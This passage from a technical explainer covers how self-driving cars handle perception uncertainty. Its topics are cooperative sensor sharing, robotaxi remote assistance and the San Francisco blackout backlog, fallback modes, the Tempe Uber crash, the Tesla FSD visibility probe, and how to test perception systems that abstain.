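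Requesting data also takes longer than sending a single message. In CoRA, the car has to receive the confidence maps, send its requests and wait for the replies. A planner should count all three steps against the time available and ignore any reply that arrives too late or with a large position error.

### What vehicles already broadcast

Current standards mostly cover a simpler service, in which vehicles and roadside units regularly broadcast what they have detected. In Europe, ETSI's *Collective Perception Service* (2023) defines messages that list detected objects and describe the sender's sensors. Senders produce these messages "quasi-periodically" rather than in response to a request about a particular place. The American counterpart, SAE International's *V2X Sensor-Sharing for Cooperative and Automated Driving* (2022), defines how vehicles and roadside units share descriptions of detected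 objects. GlobalAutoRegs' *SAE VRU Standards Development* lists a companion standard on roadside detection of pedestrians and cyclists, planned for publication in August 2026.

*Perception Sharing for Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Using Sensor Data Sharing Messages*, from the US Federal Highway Administration, describes a simulation in which delivery vehicles hide a pedestrian from an automated car turning left. A roadside lidar detects the pedestrian and broadcasts the pedestrian's position to the car.

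In *Shared Situational Awareness with V2X Communication and Set-membership Estimation*, Narri, Alanwar and colleagues set up a similar scene on a test track of the truck maker Scania, with a parked vehicle hiding the pedestrian. Their system converts each broadcast position to the receiving vehicle's frame. It assumes known limits on the errors, so it can treat each position as a region that must contain the pedestrian. If a roadside unit places the pedestrian 44 to 46 m ahead and another vehicle places them 45 to 47 m ahead, the pedestrian must be between 45 and 46 m away. If the regions don't overlap, at least one of the assumed limits is wrong.

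ETSI's messages can include the regions the sender perceives and the objects in them. This could help a receiver tell an empty place from one the sender could not observe.

A 2018 Qualcomm patent application, *Interactive Sharing of Vehicle Sensor Information* (Cheng, Baghel and colleagues), already described one vehicle requesting specified sensor data from another. But the research systems exchange features from a neural network, and Yan's method requires every vehicle to run the same network. Cars from different manufacturers are unlikely to do that, though any of them can read a standard list of objects.

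Object lists inherit every position error of the sender. In Yan's comparison, adding another vehicle's list raised the strict score on simulated OPV2V data from 61.4 to 68.9, but adding the roadside unit's list on the real DAIR-V2X recordings lowered it from 43.7 to 29.3. A car can therefore slow down for a pedestrian on a broadcast list, but it should be cautious about replacing a position measured by its own sensors with the broadcast one.

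## Asking a remote human for help

More sensor data doesn't help when the doubt is about what the data mean. Robotaxi companies often handle such doubts through remote assistance, in which a person gives advice or confirmation while the car normally keeps control of its driving. A reply usually takes seconds, which is too long for the 0.7 s left in the running example, so remote assistance mainly helps a car that has already stopped or is moving slowly.

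### A request from start to finish

Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox described their practices in letters to US Senator Edward Markey (2026). The details differ, but a typical request has five steps:

1. **Trigger.** The car's software detects an ambiguous situation, such as an unusual road closure. Motional's cars typically stop before sending a request. Waymo's may send one even when the software could proceed confidently.
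2. **Data.** The person receives views from the car's outside cameras and sensors. At Zoox, the display also shows what the car intends to do.
3. **Question.** The software sends a yes-or-no question or a plan for approval. Waymo assigns each request to a free agent with certification for that type of question.
4. **Reply.** The person answers, approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area.
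5. **Check.** The car's software compares the advice with current sensor data, then follows, delays or rejects it. In one Waymo example, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

The software keeps working on the problem while it waits. According to Waymo, it resolves the vast majority of requests itself before anyone replies.

Remote staff also help after incidents. When a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, an agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB.

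### Advice and remote driving

In remote driving, or teleoperation, a person steers, accelerates and brakes over a network. Of the seven companies, only Tesla told Senator Edward J. Markey that its staff can do this. The table also includes network delay figures from his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), which drew on follow-up questions to the companies.

| Company | What remote staff can do | Direct control of movement | One-way network delay |
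|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | Forward at 2 mph with fixed steering, never used outside training | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad (medians) |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car a short distance | Driving at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest paths | None | 333 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve or suggest plans | None | 300 ms to the person, 80 ms back |
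| May Mobility | Approve or suggest plans | None | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | None | 200 ms |
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information and advice | None | Not disclosed |

Tesla describes direct control as a last resort for moving a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. An operator can take over only when the car is going 2 mph or less. Waymo developed its tool to get a stopped car off a fast road and onto the shoulder.

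Low speed limits make network delay less dangerous. Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels 0.3 m at 2 mph, 1.3 m at 10 mph and 4.5 m at 15 m/s, the speed in the running example.

Network delay matters much less when the remote human only gives advice, because the car's software still does the braking and steering. Markey's staff object that each company sets its own limit on delay, with no federal standard. But a person needs far longer than 300 ms to examine a scene and answer, so the time taken by the slowest complete replies, including time in a queue, would be more informative than network delay. Waymo gives only an average, which it describes as "a matter of seconds" and which could include a few very long waits.

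### Staffing and the missing request rates

In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo reports that about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Roughly half worked in the United States and half in the Philippines, and only US staff handled the most complex cases. These figures date from February. By August, Waymo was deploying cars to 15 US cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

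Whether 70 agents are enough depends on how often the cars send requests and how long each request takes. All seven companies withheld their request rates. Waymo called its rate a trade secret and argued that the raw number isn't material, because its software resolves most requests alone. That is a fair reason not to treat every request as a failure, but without the rate, outsiders can't judge how much the service depends on people. Motional disclosed that the share of its remote interactions involving unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6%. The mix of requests changed, but the total may not have fallen.

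Waymo's staffing limits how much remote agents can be involved. Seventy agents working round the clock provide about 42 million seconds of work a week, or at most 106 seconds for each of 400,000 weekly trips. Agents therefore can't be supervising most of each trip, but they could be answering several short questions during every one.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes they also asked a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to cross and waited for an answer.

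This caused no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level and replies slowed. Some cars waited for replies at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m., told cars to park or return to their depots, and resumed service the next day.

Waymo reports in its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In its filing, the company counts 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and in over 96% of them the car drove on by itself. Some of those stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so dividing stops by crossings would not give a failure rate.

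The city described the consequences in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). It identified 42 incidents involving self-driving cars, compared with six the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a street that a fire crew needed. Stationary Waymo cars blocked public transport in seven incidents.

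Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. Suspending rides stops new trips but doesn't move cars that are already stuck. Mayor Daniel Lurie asked Waymo's chief executive by phone to take the cars off the roads immediately, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The city acknowledges that it can't fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the outage using its records.

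### Why a safe request rate can suddenly fail

Waymo has not published the figures needed to reconstruct its queue, but an invented example shows how such a queue can fail. If 20 agents can answer questions about traffic signals and each answer takes 30 seconds, together they can answer 40 questions a minute.

On an ordinary day, the fleet sends 20 questions a minute. If the cars send them independently, fewer than one in 200 has to wait for a free agent. More than 40 would arrive in the same minute only about once a month, and the agents would soon catch up.

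Now a blackout affects 400 cars, and each sends an extra question after every 10 minutes of driving. That adds 40 questions a minute, for a total of 60, so the backlog at first grows by 20 a minute. It eventually levels off, because a waiting car sends no new questions. If agents answer the rest of the fleet first, they have time for $\mu$ = 20 blackout questions a minute. With $N$ cars that each drive for $T$ minutes between questions, the time from question to answer settles at

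$$W=\frac{N}{\mu}-T=\frac{400}{20}-10=10\text{ minutes}.$$

Half of the 400 cars are then waiting at any moment. Small changes have large effects:

| Blackout conditions | Time to an answer | Cars waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s per answer, a question every 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 200 |
| 40 s per answer, a question every 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 300 |
| 30 s per answer, a question every 25 minutes | Under 1 minute | About 12 |

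If remote operators take a third longer to answer, perhaps because the junctions are now full of stopped cars, the wait triples. The queue almost disappears when cars ask fewer questions.

Ordinary staffing was adequate only while the cars needed help independently of one another. The blackout made hundreds of cars need help at once for the same reason, much as a shared cause can make several detectors miss the same pedestrian. A company that plans staffing from average request rates will miss this risk.

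The total number of dark signals may not have been the main problem in San Francisco. Over the 11 hours covered by Waymo's filing, the 7,000 crossings averaged about 11 a minute, which seems manageable for 70 agents. An evening surge in requests, slow answers, or a shortage of agents with the right certification could all have contributed.

### Criticism and Waymo's changes

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving safety, told Fortune that the blackout exposed an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He argued that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble, and warned that an earthquake could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking roads. In the queueing example, suspending service early would help by reducing the number of cars before the backlog forms.

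Missy Cummings of George Mason University called for federal rules that require backup remote operations, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). She and Koopman also want to require companies to get additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society writes that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not arguably belongs in a lower class of automation, one that relies on a human to take over. His possible explanations for the jams include lost communications, cars that rejected every suggestion, and poor systems for sorting and assigning requests. In its account, Waymo confirms a backlog but doesn't explain how it sorted requests. Sorting matters because some robotaxis were blocking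 others, so agents may have needed to free particular cars first.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during early deployment and is now adapting them to a larger fleet. It has added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there send fewer requests. This is sensible, because knowing that the power is out can resolve hundreds of separate requests. It wouldn't help if many cars faced a different problem that nobody had anticipated, or if the wireless network also failed.

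At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had improved staffing for major incidents but gave no numbers, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). From July 2026, California law requires companies to give first responders a phone line where they can reach a person within 30 seconds.

### When the human is wrong

A quick answer can also be wrong. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for an oncoming school bus that was picking up children. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were extended, so Texas law required traffic to wait. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.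 Nobody was hurt.

The NTSB's preliminary record shows a clear error by a remote assistant, although the agency had not yet determined the incident's probable cause. The assistant worked in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff doesn't explain the mistake.

Remote assistants may have had no part in other cases. Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes of stopped school buses by Waymo cars before the company recalled its software in December 2025, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The NTSB later began investigating another pass on 25 March, Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports. Neither article attributes those passes to a remote assistant.

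Markey's staff argue that the January case casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice. Those assurances are more convincing when a person suggests a path, because the car can use its sensors to check whether the path is clear. The car has less to check an answer against when it has asked whether a bus's signals are active, because its own sensor data didn't settle the question.

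The software can still treat the reply as evidence rather than as fact. Suppose it estimates a 90% chance that the signals are active, and agents give the wrong answer 2% of the time in either direction. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

$$\frac{0.9\times0.02}{0.9\times0.02+0.1\times0.98}=16\%.$$

That is far above the 0.1% threshold for proceeding in the earlier example, so the car should keep waiting. A single "No" would justify proceeding only if agents made this mistake less than about once in 9,000 cases. The car could request a second opinion, but two people looking at the same unclear image may make the same mistake. It could also keep checking the lights and stop arms after the reply, and stay where it is if they still appear active.

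### Which doubts a person can settle

A remote assistant brings knowledge of what a scene means, but usually has only the measurements the car already has.

| Doubt | Can a person settle it from the same data? | New data that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Is a traffic light without power, or just hard to see? | Usually, if the light is in clear view | A report of a power cut |
| Are the cars ahead parked or queueing? | Often, after watching for a few seconds | A longer look |
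| Is a clearly visible object a plastic bag or a rock? | Often | A closer view |
| Is a faint shape at night a pedestrian? | Sometimes | Radar, or a closer view |
| Is someone behind the parked van? | No | A view from another position or vehicle |
| Is a region with no lidar returns empty? | Only if another sensor has a clear view | Another sensor or a closer view |
| Which of two misaligned sensors has moved? | Rarely | An independent calibration check |

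In the running example, a person might recognise the camera's "pedestrian" as a picture on a poster. But if glare hides the scene, the person sees the same poor image as the detector. Because both rely on the same image, the person's agreement with the detector does not count as a reading from an independent second sensor.

If the answer to a question depends on something no sensor has observed, the car should get a new view instead of adding the question to the remote operators' queue.

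## What the car does while perception is undecided

A car that is waiting for another radar frame or a remote assistant's reply still has to drive. When perception can't support normal driving, the car uses a fallback, which can range from leaving more room beside a parked van to stopping in the road.

### Fallback steps from mildest to strongest

| Fallback | Doubt that justifies it | New danger |
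|---|---|---|
| Larger margins | An object is there, but its exact position or size is unclear | Less room on the other side |
| Lower speed | Something may be in the path, and more data could settle it | Rear-end collisions |
| Treating the region as occupied | An obstacle is likely, or time to decide has run out | Needless braking, or no way through |
| Simpler independent detector | The scene may be unfamiliar to the trained detector, but the sensors work | Less detail, and some missed objects |
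| Driver takeover | Conditions exceed what the system can handle, and a driver has time to respond | A driver who isn't ready |
| Minimal risk condition | No other step makes it safe to continue | A stopped car in the way |

The car doesn't have to take these steps in order. If every forward-facing sensor fails at once, larger margins won't help and the car should stop.

A lane leaves little room for uncertainty about an obstacle's position. A car 2 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.75 m on each side. If the position of a parked van has a standard deviation of 0.2 m, a margin of two standard deviations takes up 0.4 m. With a standard deviation of 0.4 m, the margin would be 0.8 m, and the car would have to move into the next lane or slow down.

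Slowing down is more flexible. Halving the speed from 15 to 7.5 m/s cuts the braking distance at 4 m/s² from 28 to 7 m. But slowing by a fixed amount isn't enough if the cause of the doubt persists, because a slow car with a blinded camera can still hit someone. The car has to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance it can confirm is free.

The idea of switching to a simpler detector comes from control engineering. In the Simplex architecture, an advanced controller drives until it threatens to violate a safety condition, and then a simpler, verified controller takes over. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) uses this architecture as a baseline. In perception, the equivalent of the simpler controller is a rule-based detector like the one in Aslam and colleagues' design. It might report "something 0.5 m wide at 45 m" without recognising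 it as a pedestrian, so the planner can't predict what the object will do and the car should drive more slowly.

Tsai and Hariri's simulations show how much the timing of a fallback matters. They gave a simulated car faulty commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a restricted area. With a monitor that checked only the current state, the fallback was triggered about 30 times per run, but the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no monitor. With a monitor that predicted the consequences of each command, the fallback was triggered about five times per run and the car completed 73% of its missions. These were planning faults, so the numbers don't apply to perception, but a late response is a problem there too. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that designers give every monitored condition a threshold, a required response and a deadline.

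Driver takeover needs the most time, and it isn't an option in a robotaxi, which has no driver to alert. If a driver takes 5 s to look up, understand the scene and act, a car at 30 m/s travels 150 m in that time. In the running example the pedestrian is only three seconds away, so the car has to brake by itself while it alerts the driver.

A minimal risk condition is a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the car can't continue its trip. To reach this state, the car may stop in its lane, pull over or drive on to a safer place. Pulling over requires reliable perception of the roadside, which the car may lack. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 m.

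### Entering and leaving a fallback

Suppose the software scores uncertainty about the lane ahead from 0 to 1, and the car slows when the score reaches 0.5. If the true uncertainty is close to 0.5, noise pushes the score back and forth across the threshold. With independent noise in each frame, a system running at 10 Hz would switch between slowing and normal driving about five times a second.

The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using one threshold to enter the fallback and a lower one to leave it. With $D_t$ for the score in frame $t$ and $\theta_{\text{out}}<\theta_{\text{in}}$,

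$$\text{mode}_t=\begin{cases}\text{fallback} & \text{if } D_t\ge\theta_{\text{in}}\\ \text{normal} & \text{if } D_t\le\theta_{\text{out}}\\ \text{mode}_{t-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The table compares a single threshold of 0.5 with a pair at 0.5 and 0.3. N stands for normal driving and F for fallback.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
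| One threshold | N | F | N | F | N | N | N | N |
| Two thresholds | N | F | F | F | F | F | F | N |

If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the gap between the thresholds is four standard deviations wide. A score with a true level of 0.5 would then fall to 0.3 by chance about once in 32,000 frames, or every 53 minutes. Real noise often persists from frame to frame, so it also makes sense to require the score to stay low for about half a second.

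The drawback of a wider gap between the two thresholds is that the car stays slow for longer after the doubt has gone. Under the earlier cost model, a single threshold would be best if changing mode carried no penalty, but repeated braking is uncomfortable and confuses the driver behind.

The car should also stay in a fallback until a sensor that can detect the obstacle has observed the region and found it free, even if the score is low. In the simulated deer scene, the alarm stopped for a few metres although the deer was still ahead. A car that sped up whenever the alarm stopped would have accelerated towards the deer.

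### Passing "unknown" to the planner

Software can easily treat an abstention as empty road by accident. This can happen when a detector drops a box because its score is too low, or when a tracker deletes an object after several missed detections. An ordinary object list also looks the same whether a region is empty or no sensor could observe it. If a grid map starts with zero in every cell and zero also means "free", all unobserved space is marked as free.

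A single probability of occupancy doesn't fully solve this. A value of 0.5 could mean that no sensor has observed the place, or that two good sensors contradict each other. The car needs a new view in the first case and an independent sensor in the second. Perception should therefore send the planner the state of the region along with the reason for it. After five lidar frames in the running example, the message might contain:

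| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Region | Own lane, 32–42 m ahead |
| State | Unknown |
| Chance of an obstacle | 7% |
| Reason | Camera reports a pedestrian; no lidar returns from there |
| Last observed free | Never |
| Valid for | 0.2 s |

The last field guards against failures in the monitoring software. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* says these can include stale information and interruptions. If no new message arrives within 0.2 s, the planner should treat the region as unknown, even if the previous message reported it as free. Observed free space also goes out of date, because a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s can get 1.5 m into an empty region in a second, and a car can get much farther.

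The planner then needs a rule for unknown regions in its path. A simple one is to stay slow enough to stop before the near edge. At a distance $d$ from that edge, with deceleration $a$ and reaction delay $t_r$, the highest allowed speed is

$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{(a t_r)^2+2ad}-a t_r.$$

With $a$ = 4 m/s² and $t_r$ = 0.3 s, the limit falls as the car approaches:

| Distance to the region | Highest speed |
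|---|---|
| 32 m | 14.8 m/s |
| 20 m | 11.5 m/s |
| 10 m | 7.8 m/s |
| 5 m | 5.2 m/s |

At 15 m/s, the car has to start braking 32 m from the region. If a radar or a closer view then shows the lane is free, the limit no longer applies and the car can speed up again. If the region stays unknown, the car stops before reaching it.

Up to that point, the car can respond more mildly to an "unknown" region than to an "occupied" one. A confirmed obstacle may justify braking hard or steering around it at once, but an unknown region rarely justifies swerving, because the car would take on a definite risk in the next lane to avoid an obstacle that probably isn't there.

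### From sensor mismatches to driving modes

Shan, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward the Cognitive-Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence*, give rules for changing modes in a full-size autonomous racing car, which reached about 256 km/h on a circuit in Abu Dhabi. The mode depends on checks of the car's estimate of its own position and speed. In Normal mode, the car drives without extra restrictions. In Degradation mode, it has a lower speed limit and plans more cautiously. In Emergency stop mode, it brakes immediately and tries to hold its heading.

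The car has two sources of position, satellite navigation and lidar. It measures speed with wheel sensors and a separate velocity sensor.

| Check | Triggers Degradation | Triggers Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|
| Missing signals | Velocity sensor | Inertial sensor, wheel speed or both position sources |
| Speed mismatch | Nothing | Velocity sensor differs too much from the wheel speed or the estimated speed |
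| Measurement far from prediction | Any sensor beyond its lower limit | Velocity sensor, or both position sources, beyond the critical limit |

If the checks give different results, the car uses the most severe mode. Losing satellite navigation alone changes nothing as long as lidar positioning works.

The rules treat a missing velocity sensor as less serious than one that contradicts the wheel measurements. This is sensible because software can make an estimate without the missing measurement, while a wrong one may already have corrupted the estimate.

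The mismatch and prediction checks trigger only if more than a set share of recent samples exceeds the limit, which avoids reactions to isolated spikes but delays the response to real faults. If a road car used a window of ten frames and a share of 60%, a sudden fault would trigger a response only after seven bad frames. At 10 Hz and 15 m/s, the car would travel about 10 m in that time.

A road car would need further rules, because Shan and colleagues' monitor doesn't compare lists of detected objects and has no separate threshold for returning to a milder mode. Braking straight ahead is also more acceptable on a racetrack than in the middle of a junction.

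### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, and an operator sat in the driver's seat. The main account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Time before impact | What the system did |
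|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | Changed the class repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and "other" |
| 1.5 s | Assumed she was stationary and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | Recognised an emergency, but suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 s | Sounded an alert and began to slow gradually |

Each time the software reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it often treated her as stationary even though she was moving steadily across the road.

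The system never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. But it detected an object 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough to avoid her.

The rest was largely due to how Uber had chosen to handle uncertainty. Because the system discarded her tracking history, being unsure what she was also left it unsure whether she was moving. It could have used the coarser label "moving object, type unknown" and kept her track. Uber had added the one-second suppression to avoid needless emergency manoeuvres that false alarms might cause. During that second, the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision when the second ended, the car only slowed gradually.

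That left the operator as the last fallback, but she was looking towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, according to NTSB findings quoted by Bus & Motorcoach News. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The car was then nearly 80 m from the point of impact, travelling at about 20 m/s. Gentle braking at 3 m/s² would have stopped it in 67 m, even if the software had not yet classified the object as a pedestrian.

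The suppression was in effect a decision to wait for more data, and when it began the car was probably already too close to stop. The car was travelling at about 19 m/s and was roughly 22 m away. Braking at 7 m/s² after a 0.3 s delay would have lowered the impact speed from about 17 to 12 m/s, which might have made the injuries less severe.

Uber later removed the suppression and changed the software to use an object's earlier positions even when its class changes, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

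### Tesla's visibility investigation

A car won't start a fallback if it fails to detect that its perception is impaired. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, is investigating whether this happened in Tesla cars using Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise.

NHTSA opened the current stage, an engineering analysis numbered EA26002, on 18 March 2026. Its notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The alleged defect is that FSD fails to detect when poor visibility has degraded its performance and fails to warn the driver appropriately. According to Just Auto, the agency has identified nine crashes, one fatal, and is checking whether six more are related. An engineering analysis is a required step before NHTSA can seek a recall,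 according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

When Tesla began removing radar from its cars, it added software to detect degraded camera vision. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software missed common conditions such as glare, or the system gave no alert until just before the crash. In several other crashes the agency found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

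Tesla started work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla has also said that a "direct photon-counting" method eliminates the degradation caused by glare. In March, NHTSA didn't yet know which cars had this method.

In July, NHTSA asked Tesla how much time passes between an obscured area coming into view and the system recognizing it, alerting the driver and disengaging (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether changes that reduced false braking caused the system to miss more real hazards. The agency asked about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us" as well, which it considers relevant to the limits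 of camera-only perception.

Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer. Its reply doesn't appear to be public, and there have been no reports of a recall or of the case closing, so the defect remains an allegation.

FSD has no lidar or radar to check the cameras against, and its fallback is a human driver. In a fused system, if glare hides the car ahead from the camera, the radar may still detect it, and the mismatch can trigger a fallback. The nine crashes are therefore weak evidence of how often fused systems would fail in the same conditions.

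The need for an early warning does carry over to robotaxis. If a driver needs three seconds to respond at 30 m/s, the car travels 90 m before the driver acts. In fog with 60 m of visibility, a warning given only once an obstacle is visible comes too late, so the system has to respond to the fog. A robotaxi likewise has to slow down before it reaches anything hidden in the fog. Its other sensors don't remove this problem, because fog can degrade lidar and cameras at the same time.

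### Stopping or continuing

Stopping seems like the natural choice for a car in doubt, and it often is. But a stopped car can be dangerous to others.

On 1 March 2026, an empty Waymo car blocked an ambulance heading to a shooting in Austin, where a gunman had killed three people and wounded 15. The ambulance had to take another route, according to Centrum.cz's *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře*, and a police officer had to move the car by hand. Over the next 20 minutes, firefighters reported up to five more Waymo cars blocking emergency routes nearby. Stationary Waymo cars had caused similar trouble during the San Francisco blackout.

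In July, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* described a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders. Some blocked ambulances and firefighters. Others drove into active emergency scenes or did not respond to flares and flashing lights. In its letter to developers, NHTSA rejected the idea that such scenes are rare "edge cases".

Continuing can be just as wrong. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that on 6 November, a Waymo car on a motorway near San Francisco tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic so that officers could clear debris. Officers had to block it with their cars.

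When a car responds to a false alarm, braking briefly rarely causes a severe crash, but stopping may block a lane for many minutes. If each car stopped needlessly once every 1,000 driving hours, a fleet of 3,000 cars driving ten hours a day would make 30 such stops every day. A car should therefore need stronger evidence to stop in a lane than to slow down, unless a collision is close.

The choice also depends on how long the car would be stationary. Let $h_s$ be the expected harm per minute of standing in the lane, $W$ the minutes until the car can move again, $h_c$ the harm per minute of driving slowly with degraded perception, and $T$ the minutes needed to reach a safer place. Continuing is better if

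$$h_c\,T<h_s\,W.$$

Suppose a side street is 150 m away, or half a minute at 5 m/s, and a recovery crew would take 20 minutes. Continuing is then better unless a minute of slow driving is more than 40 times as harmful as a minute of standing still. If a remote assistant could free the car in one minute, waiting is better once slow driving is more than twice as harmful. On a fire engine's route, $h_s$ can be so high that even a short stop is too long.

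At 5 m/s, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² after a 0.3 s delay needs less than 5 m to stop. A car with a dirty camera but a working lidar can often confirm that the next 5 m are clear and creep out of a junction. If no sensor can confirm even that, the car should stop where it is, switch on its hazard lights and call for help.

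## Testing whether a system abstains well

A perception system that can abstain needs a different kind of test from one that always answers. The assessor has to judge whether the system withheld its claims in the right cases and early enough, and whether the car then drove sensibly. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, divide any perception test into criteria, metrics, scenarios and reference data that show the true scene. They found no settled method for fitting these together. An assessor could proceed in four steps:

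1. Define the errors that matter to the planner.
2. Choose the conditions, including ones in which sensors fail.
3. Measure perception alone, mostly on recorded data.
4. Measure the whole car with its fallback, in simulation and on a track.

### Defining errors and choosing conditions

Most perception errors are harmless. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, a camera detector missed at least one object in over 40% of images but missed a car in the critical region ahead in only about 0.5%. An assessor who counts every miss would therefore reward a monitor for raising an alarm on almost half the images.

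Counting single frames can also mislead. The same study includes a safety calculation in which any frame with a missed car ahead leads to a crash. The result is 0.00051 crashes per frame, or one every three minutes at ten frames a second. That is far too pessimistic, because the study's tracker keeps following a car through eight missed frames in a row. It would be better to define a hazardous error as a run of misses long enough to change how the self-driving car drives.

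For abstention, the assessor needs to know whether the sensors had a usable view as well as whether an obstacle was there:

| | Usable view | No usable view |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle present | Should report it | Should report "unknown" |
| No obstacle | Should report free space | Should report "unknown" |

A system is right to abstain on whether someone is behind a parked van, even if nobody was there. An assessor who calls the abstention needless because the road turned out to be empty would encourage developers to build systems that guess.

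The tests should include conditions known to make perception harder, such as low sun, fog, dark clothing and a partly covered sensor. The assessor should test each condition with and without an obstacle, at several levels of severity, to see whether the system abstains more often as perception gets worse. The assessor also needs many hours of ordinary driving, where most needless abstentions occur.

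### Five measures

| Measure | Definition | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Missed hazards among answered cases | Hazards reported as free space, divided by all hazards on which perception gave an answer | Ignoring how often it abstained |
| Needless abstentions per hour | Separate episodes of "unknown" despite a usable view, per hour of driving | Counting frames instead of episodes |
| Warning time | Time left before the car must brake, when perception first flags the doubt | Reporting only the average |
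| Time to resolve a doubt | Time from the flag to a committed answer | Leaving out doubts that never resolved |
| Availability | Share of driving time spent outside a fallback | Treating a silent monitor as a good one |

Suppose a test includes 200 pedestrians in the car's lane. Perception reports 150, marks 40 as unknown and reports free space for the other 10. It therefore misses 10 of the 160 pedestrians for which it gives an answer, or 6.3%. A system that abstained on 190 and reported the other 10 correctly would miss 0% of the cases it answered, but would be useless. A fair test compares systems at the same availability, as with a risk-coverage curve.

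Warning time uses the earlier formula for how long the car can hold its speed. At 15 m/s, with braking at 4 m/s² and a 0.3 s delay, the car has 0.8 s of warning if the system flags a doubt at 45 m. If the system flags it at 30 m, the warning time is −0.2 s, so the car can no longer stop in time at that braking rate. The share of warnings below zero is more informative than the mean, because a few very early warnings can raise the mean enough to hide many late ones.

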